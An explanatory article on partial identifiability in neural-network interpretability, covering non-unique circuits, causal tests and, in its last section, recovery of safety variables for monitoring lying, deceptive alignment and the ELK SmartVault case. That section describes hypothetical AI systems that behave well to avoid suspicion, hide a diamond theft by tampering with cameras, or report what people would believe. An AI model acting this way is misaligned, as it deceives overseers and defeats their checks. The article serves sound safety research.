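# Partial identifiability as a goal for interpretability of large models

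## What it means to identify a variable inside a model

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what neural networks represent and compute internally. Engineers choose a large language model's architecture, data and training procedure, but they do not write the rules it uses to turn a question into an answer. Training produces those rules as billions of numerical weights. Researchers can read every weight and still not know, for example, whether the model represents a statement as false while outputting it.

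Partial identifiability is a standard for judging what interpretability research has found. A quantity is identifiable when the evidence and assumptions allow only one answer about it, apart from ambiguities stated in advance. Identifiability is partial when this holds for some quantities but not for the full explanation. The idea comes from statistics and econometrics. It matters for neural networks because many incompatible explanations of a network often fit the evidence equally well. Some researchers therefore propose recovering only the variables that bear on safety.

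### Activations, layers and features

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one vector (a list of numbers) into another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as a recursion in which the input is a⁽⁰⁾, layer *l* computes a⁽ˡ⁾ from a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, and the last vector is the output. The vectors in between are the network's activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. The state after any layer is therefore the encoded input plus everything the layers so far have added.

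Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that individual neurons, the single numbers in an activation, often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. Many researchers now look for concepts in directions in the space of activations instead. Under the linear representation hypothesis, if φ is the direction for a concept and h is the activation for some input, the projection φᵀh measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a positive multiple of φ to h should make the model behave as if there were more of it. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings, because some features spread over several dimensions or follow a curved surface. Joshi and colleagues define a feature more broadly as any subspace, which could be a line, a plane or something larger.

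Directions in the residual stream raise a difficulty that neurons do not, because nothing singles out the stream's individual axes. Rotating the whole coordinate system and adjusting the weights that read from the stream and write to it would leave the computation unchanged. The same rotation applied to a layer's hidden units would change the result, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately.

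A network is also a causal system. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, treat a network and a distribution of inputs as a structural causal model in which the activations are the variables and the network's connections determine which variables depend directly on which others. An intervention, written do(h := h̃), sets one variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. An experimenter might set h̃ to zero or copy it from a run on a different prompt. A related method adds a steering vector to the activations, meant to push the model's behaviour in a particular direction. Few sciences allow this much control; a neuroscientist, for example, cannot overwrite the state of a brain region and rerun the same second of thought.

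### Estimands and equivalence classes

Even with full access to a system, more than one explanation of it may fit the evidence. Suppose a network holds two non-negative quantities, a and b, and every available measurement depends only on their sum, which is 5. The pairs (0, 5), (2, 3) and (4.5, 0.5) all fit, as do infinitely many others. These pairs form an equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that cannot be distinguished using the available evidence. The estimand is the exact quantity that a method is meant to determine. The evidence is enough to determine a + b, but if the estimand is a or b alone, every value in the interval [0, 5] remains possible.

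Joshi and colleagues define an estimand as identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for all members of a class and different values for different classes. The example fits this definition closely, since the sum is 5 everywhere on the line a + b = 5 and 6 everywhere on the line a + b = 6. An investigator who learns the sum knows which line the truth is on, but not where on the line.

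More measurements of the same kind would estimate the sum more precisely but would not help determine the value of *a*. A larger sample reduces statistical error, but even an infinite sample would not fix a failure of identification. The economist Tjalling Koopmans drew this distinction in 1949, and Manski (2026) builds on it in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*.

Equivalence classes in real networks can be very large. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then searched all the network's circuits, meaning the subsets of its components that might produce the behaviour, and found 85 that reproduced it without error. Each could be interpreted as a sequence of logic gates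 in about 536 consistent ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations for a function with four possible inputs. Such toy networks differ greatly from language models, and the count for a large model is unknown because nobody can enumerate its circuits. But the same researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem is not limited to the smallest networks.

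*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an algebraic version of the argument. If v is a steering vector and v₀ is a vector that, to a linear approximation, has no effect on the output for any prompt, then v + βv₀ steers the model just as v does for every number β. The same thing happens in the a + b example, where adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the sum unchanged. The argument requires that a nonzero v₀ exists, and it holds only as far as the linear approximation does.

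### Two senses of partial identification

The sum of 5 illustrates two meanings of partial identification. The first is a bound, where the evidence confines *a* to an interval but doesn't determine its value. The second is selective recovery, where the evidence determines some quantities completely and leaves others undetermined.

In econometrics, partial identification means placing bounds on a quantity. Manski calls a quantity partially identified when data and assumptions rule out some of its conceivable values but leave more than one. The remaining values form the identified set. The simplest case is missing data. Suppose that 80% of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question and that 60% of those who answer say yes. The recorded yeses make up 48% of the sample. The other 20% might all have said no, or all yes, so the true share lies between 48% and 68%. The width of this interval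 equals the share of missing answers, so a bigger survey with the same response rate will not narrow it.

An investigator who assumes that the people who kept silent resemble those who answered gets a single number, 60%, but it is only as credible as that assumption. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions yield sharper conclusions that deserve less trust. Weaker assumptions can still narrow the range of possible answers without reducing it to a point. In one of his examples, separate data on three clinicians' patients put the probability of survival in the intervals [0.4, 0.7], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.5, 1]. If the probability is assumed to be the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three intervals, so between 0.5 and 0.6. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recommends first finding every value that could have generated the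 data, then adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each shrinks the set.

The method requires bounded quantities, which limits its use on neural networks. Manski notes that if the missing outcomes could take any value, the data place no bound on the average. The method suits the probability that a model refuses a request, because that probability lies between 0 and 1. A raw activation usually has no natural limits, so any bound on it must come from an assumption. In the a + b example, that assumption was non-negativity, without which a could be any number.

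A plan to recover only chosen variables relies on identification in the sense of selective recovery. Its usefulness depends entirely on which quantities the evidence determines. If the evidence determines a + b but not a, someone who needs only the sum has everything they need, while someone who needs a has learned rather little, however precisely the sum is known.

### Why reconstruction error cannot name the coordinates

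Researchers who do not know in advance which variables a network uses often train an autoencoder on its activations. The encoder turns each activation into a set of coordinates, and the decoder turns the coordinates back into an activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the original activation and the decoder's output. A low error does not prove that the coordinates mean anything.

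Take an autoencoder with two coordinates, and suppose that z₁ tracks how much speech an audio clip contains and z₂ how much music. Now build a second autoencoder whose encoder rotates these coordinates before passing them on:

u = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂  
v = −0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂

A clip of pure speech with z = (5, 0) now has the coordinates (3, −4). The new decoder first undoes the rotation (z₁ = 0.6u − 0.8v gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and z₂ = 0.8u + 0.6v gives 0), then applies the old decoder. The two autoencoders therefore produce the same output for every clip and have the same error, even though one coordinate represents speech in the first and each coordinate mixes speech and music in the second. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about any invertible remixing, including nonlinear ones.

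The rotation leaves the plane unchanged, so both autoencoders keep the same information about the clip. Only the choice of axes is arbitrary, and settling it requires a further criterion. Sparse autoencoders are trained to favour coordinates that are mostly zero, which for this clip means (5, 0) over (3, −4). That preference is an assumption about how the network stores information, and the reconstruction error cannot test it.

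### Degrees of recovery

Some ambiguity nearly always remains, so identifiability results specify which ambiguity it is. Suppose three variables matter inside a network: t, the degree to which the model takes a statement to be false; s, its confidence; and m, the topic. The table lists three degrees of recovery, from weak to strong, with example coordinates that a method might return at each. The last column gives the task for which Joshi and colleagues suggest that degree is enough.

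| Recovery | Possible coordinates | Suggested task |
|---|---|---|
| Up to an invertible linear map | t + s − m, 2s + m, t − 3m | Sorting inputs into two classes |
| By block, with t and s as one block | t + s, t − s, 4m | Steering |
| Element by element, up to order and scale | 3s, −2t, 0.5m | Editing a piece of knowledge |

Recovery up to an invertible linear map loses no information, but each recovered coordinate may be a mixture of all the variables. A linear classifier can still extract a variable as a weighted sum of the coordinates, but it needs labelled examples to learn the weights. Block recovery (block-identifiability) separates a group of variables from all others but leaves the members of the group mixed with each other. For example, if one block held the model's attitude to the truth of a statement and its confidence, but not the topic, an engineer could change the attitude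 without changing the topic, but might also change the confidence. Some theorems guarantee block recovery under assumptions about how the data vary.

Element-by-element recovery is the strongest of the three degrees, but it can still leave a variable's sign and scale undetermined. For example, a recovered coordinate might equal −2t, which rises when t falls. A monitor built on that coordinate would still need a few labelled cases to establish which end of the scale means "false" and what value should trigger the alarm. Joshi and colleagues treat the weakest degree that suffices for a given task in practice as an open research question.

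### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Some kinds of evidence narrow an equivalence class more than others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a three-rung ladder, and evidence from a lower rung does not by itself answer a question on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the ladder with refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

The lowest rung is association. An investigator collects activations h from prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, and checks whether h predicts refusal y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. A successful probe shows that refusal is decodable from this layer. It doesn't show that the model represents refusal there, let alone that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept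 that affects both h and the refusal.

On the middle rung, intervention, the investigator overwrites h with a chosen value h̃ and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary rate of refusal. A difference shows that changing this activation changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the investigator has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that, besides the direction in the residual stream that can switch refusal on and off, undiscovered structures may also affect refusal.

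The counterfactual rung concerns a single case, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak prompt that worked. Pearl's method has three steps: infer the background conditions that produced the observed run, change the variable, and run the model forward with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that standard interventions carry out only the second step, because the other two require a structural model that specifies what stays fixed.

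This objection seems too strict for raw activations. The network is itself such a model, and an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and one activation changed. The objection has more force for concepts. Asking what would have happened had the model "recognised the request as harmful" assumes we know which activations make up that recognition and which others should change with it.

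Researchers often describe their results in language from a higher rung than their methods. Joshi and colleagues compared method and wording for 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. This figure is rough, because a language model made the initial annotations and the count depends heavily on how one reads verbs like "encodes".

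### Underspecification and overdetermination

Explanations can fail to be unique for two reasons. Underspecification means that many models predict the data equally well. If every false statement in a labelled set is longer than the true ones, a probe that detects length will score as well as one that detects falsehood. At most one of them has found what the investigator wanted, and the scores do not show which. Overdetermination is a property of the network itself, in which several pathways are each sufficient to produce the behaviour.

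*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal case of overdetermination. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is Y = A OR B. A common test of a circuit sets everything outside it to zero and checks whether the behaviour remains. The circuit containing only A passes, as do the one containing only B and the one containing both. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves the first two tied, because A and B are symmetrical and no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

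Different interventions can distinguish these explanations. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 while X is 0 rules out the explanation that includes only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both nodes remains.

The remedies therefore differ. Against underspecification, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the kinds of explanation allowed, for instance by limiting how complex a probe may be. Against overdetermination, it recommends testing the network further, chiefly through more targeted interventions. As long as one of the candidate explanations is exactly right, further tests can only shrink the set of candidates that fit the results. The tests to run were obvious in the two-node example, but in a large network the redundant pathways may operate only in certain contexts,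 and finding the interventions that expose them is an open problem. The problem is also practical. An engineer who finds and deletes pathway A will see no change in the output, because pathway B still carries the signal.

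## The case for recovering the full mechanism

Some researchers want interpretability to recover a network's whole mechanism, meaning every internal step by which it turns an input into an output. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gives the goal as "to fully understand how neural networks work". In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, compares the ideal tool to an MRI scanner that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". He adds that partial progress is useful too, since every advance makes a model's problems easier to diagnose.

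### Why aim for a complete account

A plan to recover only the variables that matter for safety requires someone to name those variables first, and researchers who look for a named variable tend to find something resembling it. Chris Olah (2023) warns in *Interpretability Dreams* that "it's quite easy to be misled and confused by neural networks", because so much of their computation correlates with whatever hypothesis a researcher brings. For example, in an image classifier with a dog-head detector, the layers just before the detector already respond to snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe on one of those layers can combine these features to predict dog heads very accurately, so a researcher using the probe would report a dog-head detector in a layer that only detects the parts.

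Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, recommends working from the bottom up instead, identifying features and the weights between them without a theory of what ought to be there. Statements about a small enough circuit become mathematical questions, and looser claims about the whole model could then be based on them. But the dog example doesn't show that a complete account is needed, because knowing the features of a few neighbouring layers would have been enough to catch the mistake.

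Another argument is that knowing the mechanism helps us predict what a model will do in new situations. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers correctly in a thousand tests. It might have memorised the sums, or it might carry digits as people do, and we can't predict how it will handle three-digit numbers without knowing which. Gao applies this reasoning to safety methods. If developers know why a method works, it is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before it fails. Gao compares current practice to fixing broken software by toggling settings until the fault goes away.

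A complete account of a model is most clearly needed to show that the model will never do something. Developers would like to be able to claim, in Olah's example, that "a model will never lie". That claim covers every input, whereas ordinary testing estimates how often something happens on a given distribution of inputs. Olah suggests that enumerating a complete set of features might offer a way to reason about all of a model's behaviour at once, but calls the idea vague and highly speculative. Amodei similarly suggests that looking inside a model might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which they now discover only by trying them. An account of 95% of a model's components would not be enough for either purpose if the other 5% could produce a lie or allow a jailbreak.

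A commenter on Gao's essay uses this last argument against the goal of full understanding. The commenter argues that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, yet answering even one question with certainty would require all of it, to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. On this view the goal is unattainable, and anyone who settles for good heuristic arguments is already a pragmatist. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible and defends the work as a big bet with a big payoff. AI systems might do much of the reading, but Olah doubts whether people should trust one model's audit of another.

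### How far circuit analysis has come

Most work towards this goal studies circuits. The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model must complete a sentence such as "After Alice and Bob left, Bob gave the keys to" with the right name. In 2022 researchers found a circuit for this task in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. By Gao's account, the circuit has more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words, and each head has 64 channels. The circuit leaves out the model's other main components, blocks of neurons called MLPs.

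Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day. To do this, the team trained new models to be sparse, so the comparison with GPT-2 is not quite fair. Gao guesses that the method will extend to existing models and hopes to see an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

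Work on commercial models is broader but less rigorous. When Claude answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic's researchers can trace a path from a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature and on to "Austin". Amodei wrote in 2025 that they had found only a small number of such circuits and expected there to be millions. They had also found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues wrote that current tools still fell far short of the coverage and robustness required for a comprehensive understanding, and that detailed analysis of the largest models was sometimes intractable.

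Reported success rates can also overstate how well a circuit works. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of scoring a circuit. The strict way keeps only the connections that the search selected. The common way keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, so it scores a larger circuit than the one researchers report. In the paper's experiments, scoring the common way raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

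### Many explanations of one small network

Better tools and more computing power might solve these problems, but the main objection to the ambitious programme would remain. Even if researchers could test every candidate explanation of a network, more than one might pass. Méloux and colleagues used the field's own criteria to check whether this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

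They distinguish two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. They judge the circuit by its error, the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the full network, and the interpretation by its consistency. An interpretation is consistent if running a step in the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same answer as translating first and then running the algorithm's step.

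In the "what-then-where" approach, researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They test the mapping between algorithm and network with interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. The mapping is perfect if, for every pair of inputs, intervening on the algorithm and on the network has the same effect on both outputs.

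Neither strategy yielded a unique answer for the small XOR network described earlier. For "where-then-what", Méloux and colleagues deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then went through each circuit layer by layer, listing every logic gate that matched each neuron's activations, so a single circuit could have hundreds of interpretations. For "what-then-where", they tried only two candidate algorithms. Both fitted perfectly, with 159 minimal mappings in total.

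Some of this freedom comes from choosing the cutoff that turns a neuron's continuous activation into the 0 or 1 of a logic gate. In another of their XOR networks, one neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when only one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. A cutoff of −0.003 makes it a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. A cutoff of 0.321 makes it a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. Each choice leads to 12 consistent interpretations of the circuit.

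This part of the count seems to come from insisting on logic gates. Someone who described the neuron as counting how many inputs are on would not need to choose a cut. But that description would not reduce the number of circuits, because they differ in which neurons and connections they contain.

The number of explanations grows quickly with network size. Méloux and colleagues trained many networks with two hidden layers. As they increased the width of each layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit figures are underestimates, because the search skipped any circuit that kept 70% or more of the network.

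The count of 3,209 valid circuits covers only the last layers of the network for handwritten digits, because the full network was too big to search. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

How much the choice of circuit matters depends on what the explanation is for. All 85 circuits compute XOR correctly, so someone who only wants to predict the output can use any of them. In a language model, the choice could matter even for prediction, because circuits that agree on the test prompts might disagree on other prompts. Claims that a model lacks a mechanism are affected most, because even if one faithful circuit has no component for deception, another equally faithful circuit in the same model might have one.

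### Does the problem carry over to language models?

Méloux and colleagues hold that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale must show why. One possible reason is that a network that must perform more tasks has less room for redundancy. They tested this by training networks with three neurons per layer on one to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but did not change significantly beyond that.

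*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a later ICLR abstract from 2026, reports that in small networks, wider layers bring significantly more equivalent circuits, and simpler tasks also bring more redundant ones. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlate only weakly with uniqueness. Large language models have very wide layers but also perform a great many difficult tasks, so width and task difficulty should have opposite effects on the number of equivalent circuits, and we can't tell from these results which effect would be stronger.

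Several groups therefore looked at language models directly in 2026. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits that still work when every other connection is set to zero. They penalized reusing connections from circuits they had already found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, scored the correct name above the wrong one in every test sentence but shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across the two.

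Chen and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that such circuits must exist. Near a given input, each connection contributes to the output roughly independently of the others. A large model has so many possible subsets of connections that some must add up to nearly the same total, much as 2 + 7 and 4 + 5 both make 9. If the correct answer leads by a clear margin, a small difference in the total will not change the model's answer.

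Chen and colleagues' results are less damaging to the idea of a single mechanism than the 4.1% suggests. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 cuts accuracy to 46%, close to guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remain, so the two circuits are not independent routes through the model. Twenty circuits found with the penalty shared only 11 connections, but those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues deny that this core is indispensable, because when they split the task by sentence pattern, they found good circuits for each pattern that avoid the three most important connections.

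The criterion also accounts for some of the variety. IOI accuracy depends only on which of two names the model prefers. When Chen and colleagues used a search method that optimises for the task alone, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When the same method had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word, the figure rose to 34%. A stricter criterion admits fewer circuits, though 34% overlap is still far from a unique circuit.

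Makou and colleagues go further and argue that many different circuits can be one mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, which are open research models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token (a word or part of a word) that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. The task varied only in how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but each kind worked on the other's prompts. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and their tests distinguished the two.

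If this holds generally, the ambitious programme could change its target from the exact list of connections, which would not be identifiable, to the computation that the circuits share, which might be. However, copying is a very simple task, and when *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices, the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore need to test whether two circuits do the same thing before treating them as one.

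Uniqueness may even vary from question to question within one model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step questions in three language models with one to two billion parameters. One question leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from there to the villain, Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their activations from the simpler question about the hero, which often made the model answer "Simba". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

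The full group changed the model's top answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the original answer had a smaller lead, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had a larger one. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new cases. It is plausible, though, because a smaller lead is easier to overturn, so more combinations of neurons will be strong enough to overturn it.

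### Simplicity and other tie-breakers

When several explanations fit, researchers can try to choose between them on other grounds. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite a case in which two teams published contradictory but apparently valid explanations of the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose settling such cases by explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. For choosing between explanations, they consider the most important virtues to be simplicity, success on data that was not available when the explanation was devised, and being hard to vary.

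An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it raises its score, log Acc(E) − k(E). Acc(E) is the probability that E assigns to the observed data, and k(E) measures E's complexity. An extra clause that raises log Acc(E) by 2 but k(E) by 5 lowers the score by 3, so it isn't worth adding.

Testing explanations on new data can separate them only if their predictions differ. The XOR circuits all produce the same outputs, so choosing among them depends mostly on simplicity, which has no agreed measure. One could count the parts of an explanation, measure its length in bits or find the shortest program that generates it, and these methods may rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right definition of simplicity as an open question. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node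 is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Training also doesn't guarantee that a network is simple. In the two-pathway network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the smallest faithful circuits each leave out half of the real mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that circuits are never unique unless they are required to be minimal, because you can always change the coordinates of an internal variable or add a variable that does nothing. But earlier work showed that finding minimal circuits is computationally intractable.

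Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs, a method that gives simplicity a concrete meaning. It turns an explanation into a mathematical proof that the model's accuracy is at least some value. A better explanation should give a higher guaranteed value, a shorter proof or both. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models.

In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a unique correct explanation, its "ur-explanation", which is an idealised account in terms of the structures the network has learned. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations layer by layer, so reproducing the outputs is not enough. This standard would rule out many circuits that work only in isolation. But a complete list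 of the weights would meet it perfectly without helping anyone understand the model, so a measure of simplicity is also needed.

### Stricter causal tests

Tougher experiments avoid the question of what counts as simple. Yavuz shows how much the usual experiments can miss. In a small model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's lead for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' effects were roughly additive, and the result carried over to rephrased and new questions. By normal standards, this is good evidence that these neurons help the model recall capitals.

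Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from questions about other countries, and the model's preference barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on that constant signal, but there was no evidence that it carried information about any particular capital.

Méloux and colleagues suggest applying the theory of causal abstraction in full, since interchange tests use only part of it. An explanation would then have to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for each component it omits. Stricter tests restored uniqueness in the two-pathway network, though that network is tiny.

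*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses a related problem, which is that researchers can get a very different circuit when they swap their examples for others with the same meaning. The paper offers guarantees that the circuit will stay stable under such changes. This makes results easier to reproduce, but a stable method can still be arbitrary if it always returns the same one of many equally good circuits.

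Gao expects progress to come from adopting stricter measures as methods improve. For now, the strongest measures Gao's team can devise give every existing technique "a score of precisely zero", so researchers use weaker ones, which both circuits and competing explanations can pass.

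## The case for recovering only the safety-relevant variables

If researchers can't recover a model's full mechanism, or if there is no single mechanism to find, they could aim to recover less. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't need to know how it conjugates French verbs, and might need to know only a few things, such as whether the model represents its own statements as false.

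The argument for this smaller goal has three premises:

1. Safety decisions depend on a small number of quantities.
2. Evidence can determine those quantities even when it leaves the mechanism open.
3. Recovering less requires weaker assumptions, so the results deserve more trust.

Different people hold different parts of this argument. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, come closest to defending the premise that a few quantities are enough. They describe a case where one honest answer from an AI system would let people avoid a disaster without having to understand "anything else about the AI's mental state". They also suggest that honest answers to very narrow questions might be enough to define an acceptable objective for a much more powerful system.

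None of the following authors defends the whole argument. Joshi and colleagues support the other two premises by arguing that different tasks need different degrees of recovery, but they don't claim that safety depends on only a few variables. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that the evidence determines the one variable they want, and much of their report explains why it might not. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety: A Review*, define partial interpretability as work on the aspects of a model's behaviour that matter most for an application, but they say their field aims to reverse engineer networks completely.

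Recovering groups of variables never requires stronger assumptions than recovering every variable separately, because any assumptions sufficient for the second goal are also sufficient for the first. It often requires weaker ones. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) shows, for example, that under a mild condition on the later layers, training the same kind of model again yields nearly the same internal representation, up to a rigid transformation such as a rotation. To match individual coordinates, up to their order and sign, the paper applies independent component analysis, which looks for axes along which the coordinates are statistically independent. This step requires an extra assumption that isn't needed to match the representations up to a rigid transformation. However, the result only establishes that the trained models' representations match,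 not that they correspond to anything a safety team cares about.

Recovering only the safety-relevant variables also raises a general worry. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on an incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and they list the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem.

### Candidate variables

The most obvious candidate for a safety-relevant variable is whether a model is asserting a statement it takes to be false. This matters because a tester who doesn't know the truth can't detect a lie from the output. Bereska and Gavves list checks for honesty and deception among the uses of interpretability after training.

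A model's goals matter for a similar reason. Bereska and Gavves discuss deceptive alignment, a hypothetical case in which a model behaves well to avoid suspicion while pursuing some other aim. Behavioural tests can't distinguish such a model from a well-meaning one if both pass. Bereska and Gavves also mention looking for internal search, the process of considering possible actions and picking one. If developers could find it, they might be able to redirect it toward a different objective. But nobody knows whether a large model has a single variable that could be called its goal, so it is unclear what a method should recover.

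A model's verdict on whether an input is safe is much easier to define, because the model can state it. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three models that process both images and text on pairs of safe and unsafe inputs. It copied internal states from the run on one input into the run on the other and recorded the layer at which copying the final token's state began to carry over most of the verdict. In 153 of 160 pairs, this layer was within one layer of the model's typical value. Copying in the opposite direction gave nearly the same layers. A developer could use this result to decide where to put a monitor. But the experiment only identifies the layer, and a token's full state at that layer contains much besides the verdict.

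Other candidates are the detection of harmful content and the tendency to refuse. If a model detects that a request is harmful but complies anyway, the fault lies between detection and refusal, and developers would want to know that before choosing a remedy. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) reports an experiment on features that a language model had classified as safety-related from automatically generated descriptions. Multiplying the features' strength by 2.5 reduced the toxicity of answers to harmful prompts by up to 32%, and weakening them raised toxicity above its normal level. The paper concludes that the features are genuine safety-relevant directions. Together, the two results are good evidence that the features influence toxicity, but they don't show that each feature represents what its description says.

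### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem posed by Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, is an early case of a goal limited to one variable. They imagine an AI system called the SmartVault that guards a diamond. A predictor takes in camera observations and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches many action sequences for one whose predicted video looks good to people.

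Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it. The predicted video would look fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted that video correctly without representing the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there. If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without finding out how the tampering works.

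To get an answer, they would train a "reporter", an extra output that reads the predictor's internal state. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so the reporter trains on those and has to generalise to the rest. Two different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

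| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft hidden by tampering | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can include the first two rows but not the third, because human labellers would get that row wrong. Both reporters therefore have the same training loss and differ only on the third row, where the answer matters. If some mislabelled cases get into the data, they favour the human simulator, which reproduces people's mistakes.

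The two reporters belong to the same equivalence class. Restricting the goal to a single yes-or-no variable made the answer easier to use but didn't make the variable identifiable.

Later proposals had the same difficulty. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more or are harder to predict. A human simulator could earn this reward by adding noise. Suppose a person watching a certain kind of video would give a 90% chance that the diamond is there. The simulator could answer yes in 90% of such cases, using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to choose which ones. Its answers would depend on the predictor's state without reporting what that state represents.

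*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a person's. A person might think of a diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", while the predictor might record what occupies each point in space. This translation is simple, since one only has to find the point that holds a diamond and check which description covers it. For a less familiar internal model, nobody may know what the translation should look like, so they couldn't check whether a reporter had learned it.

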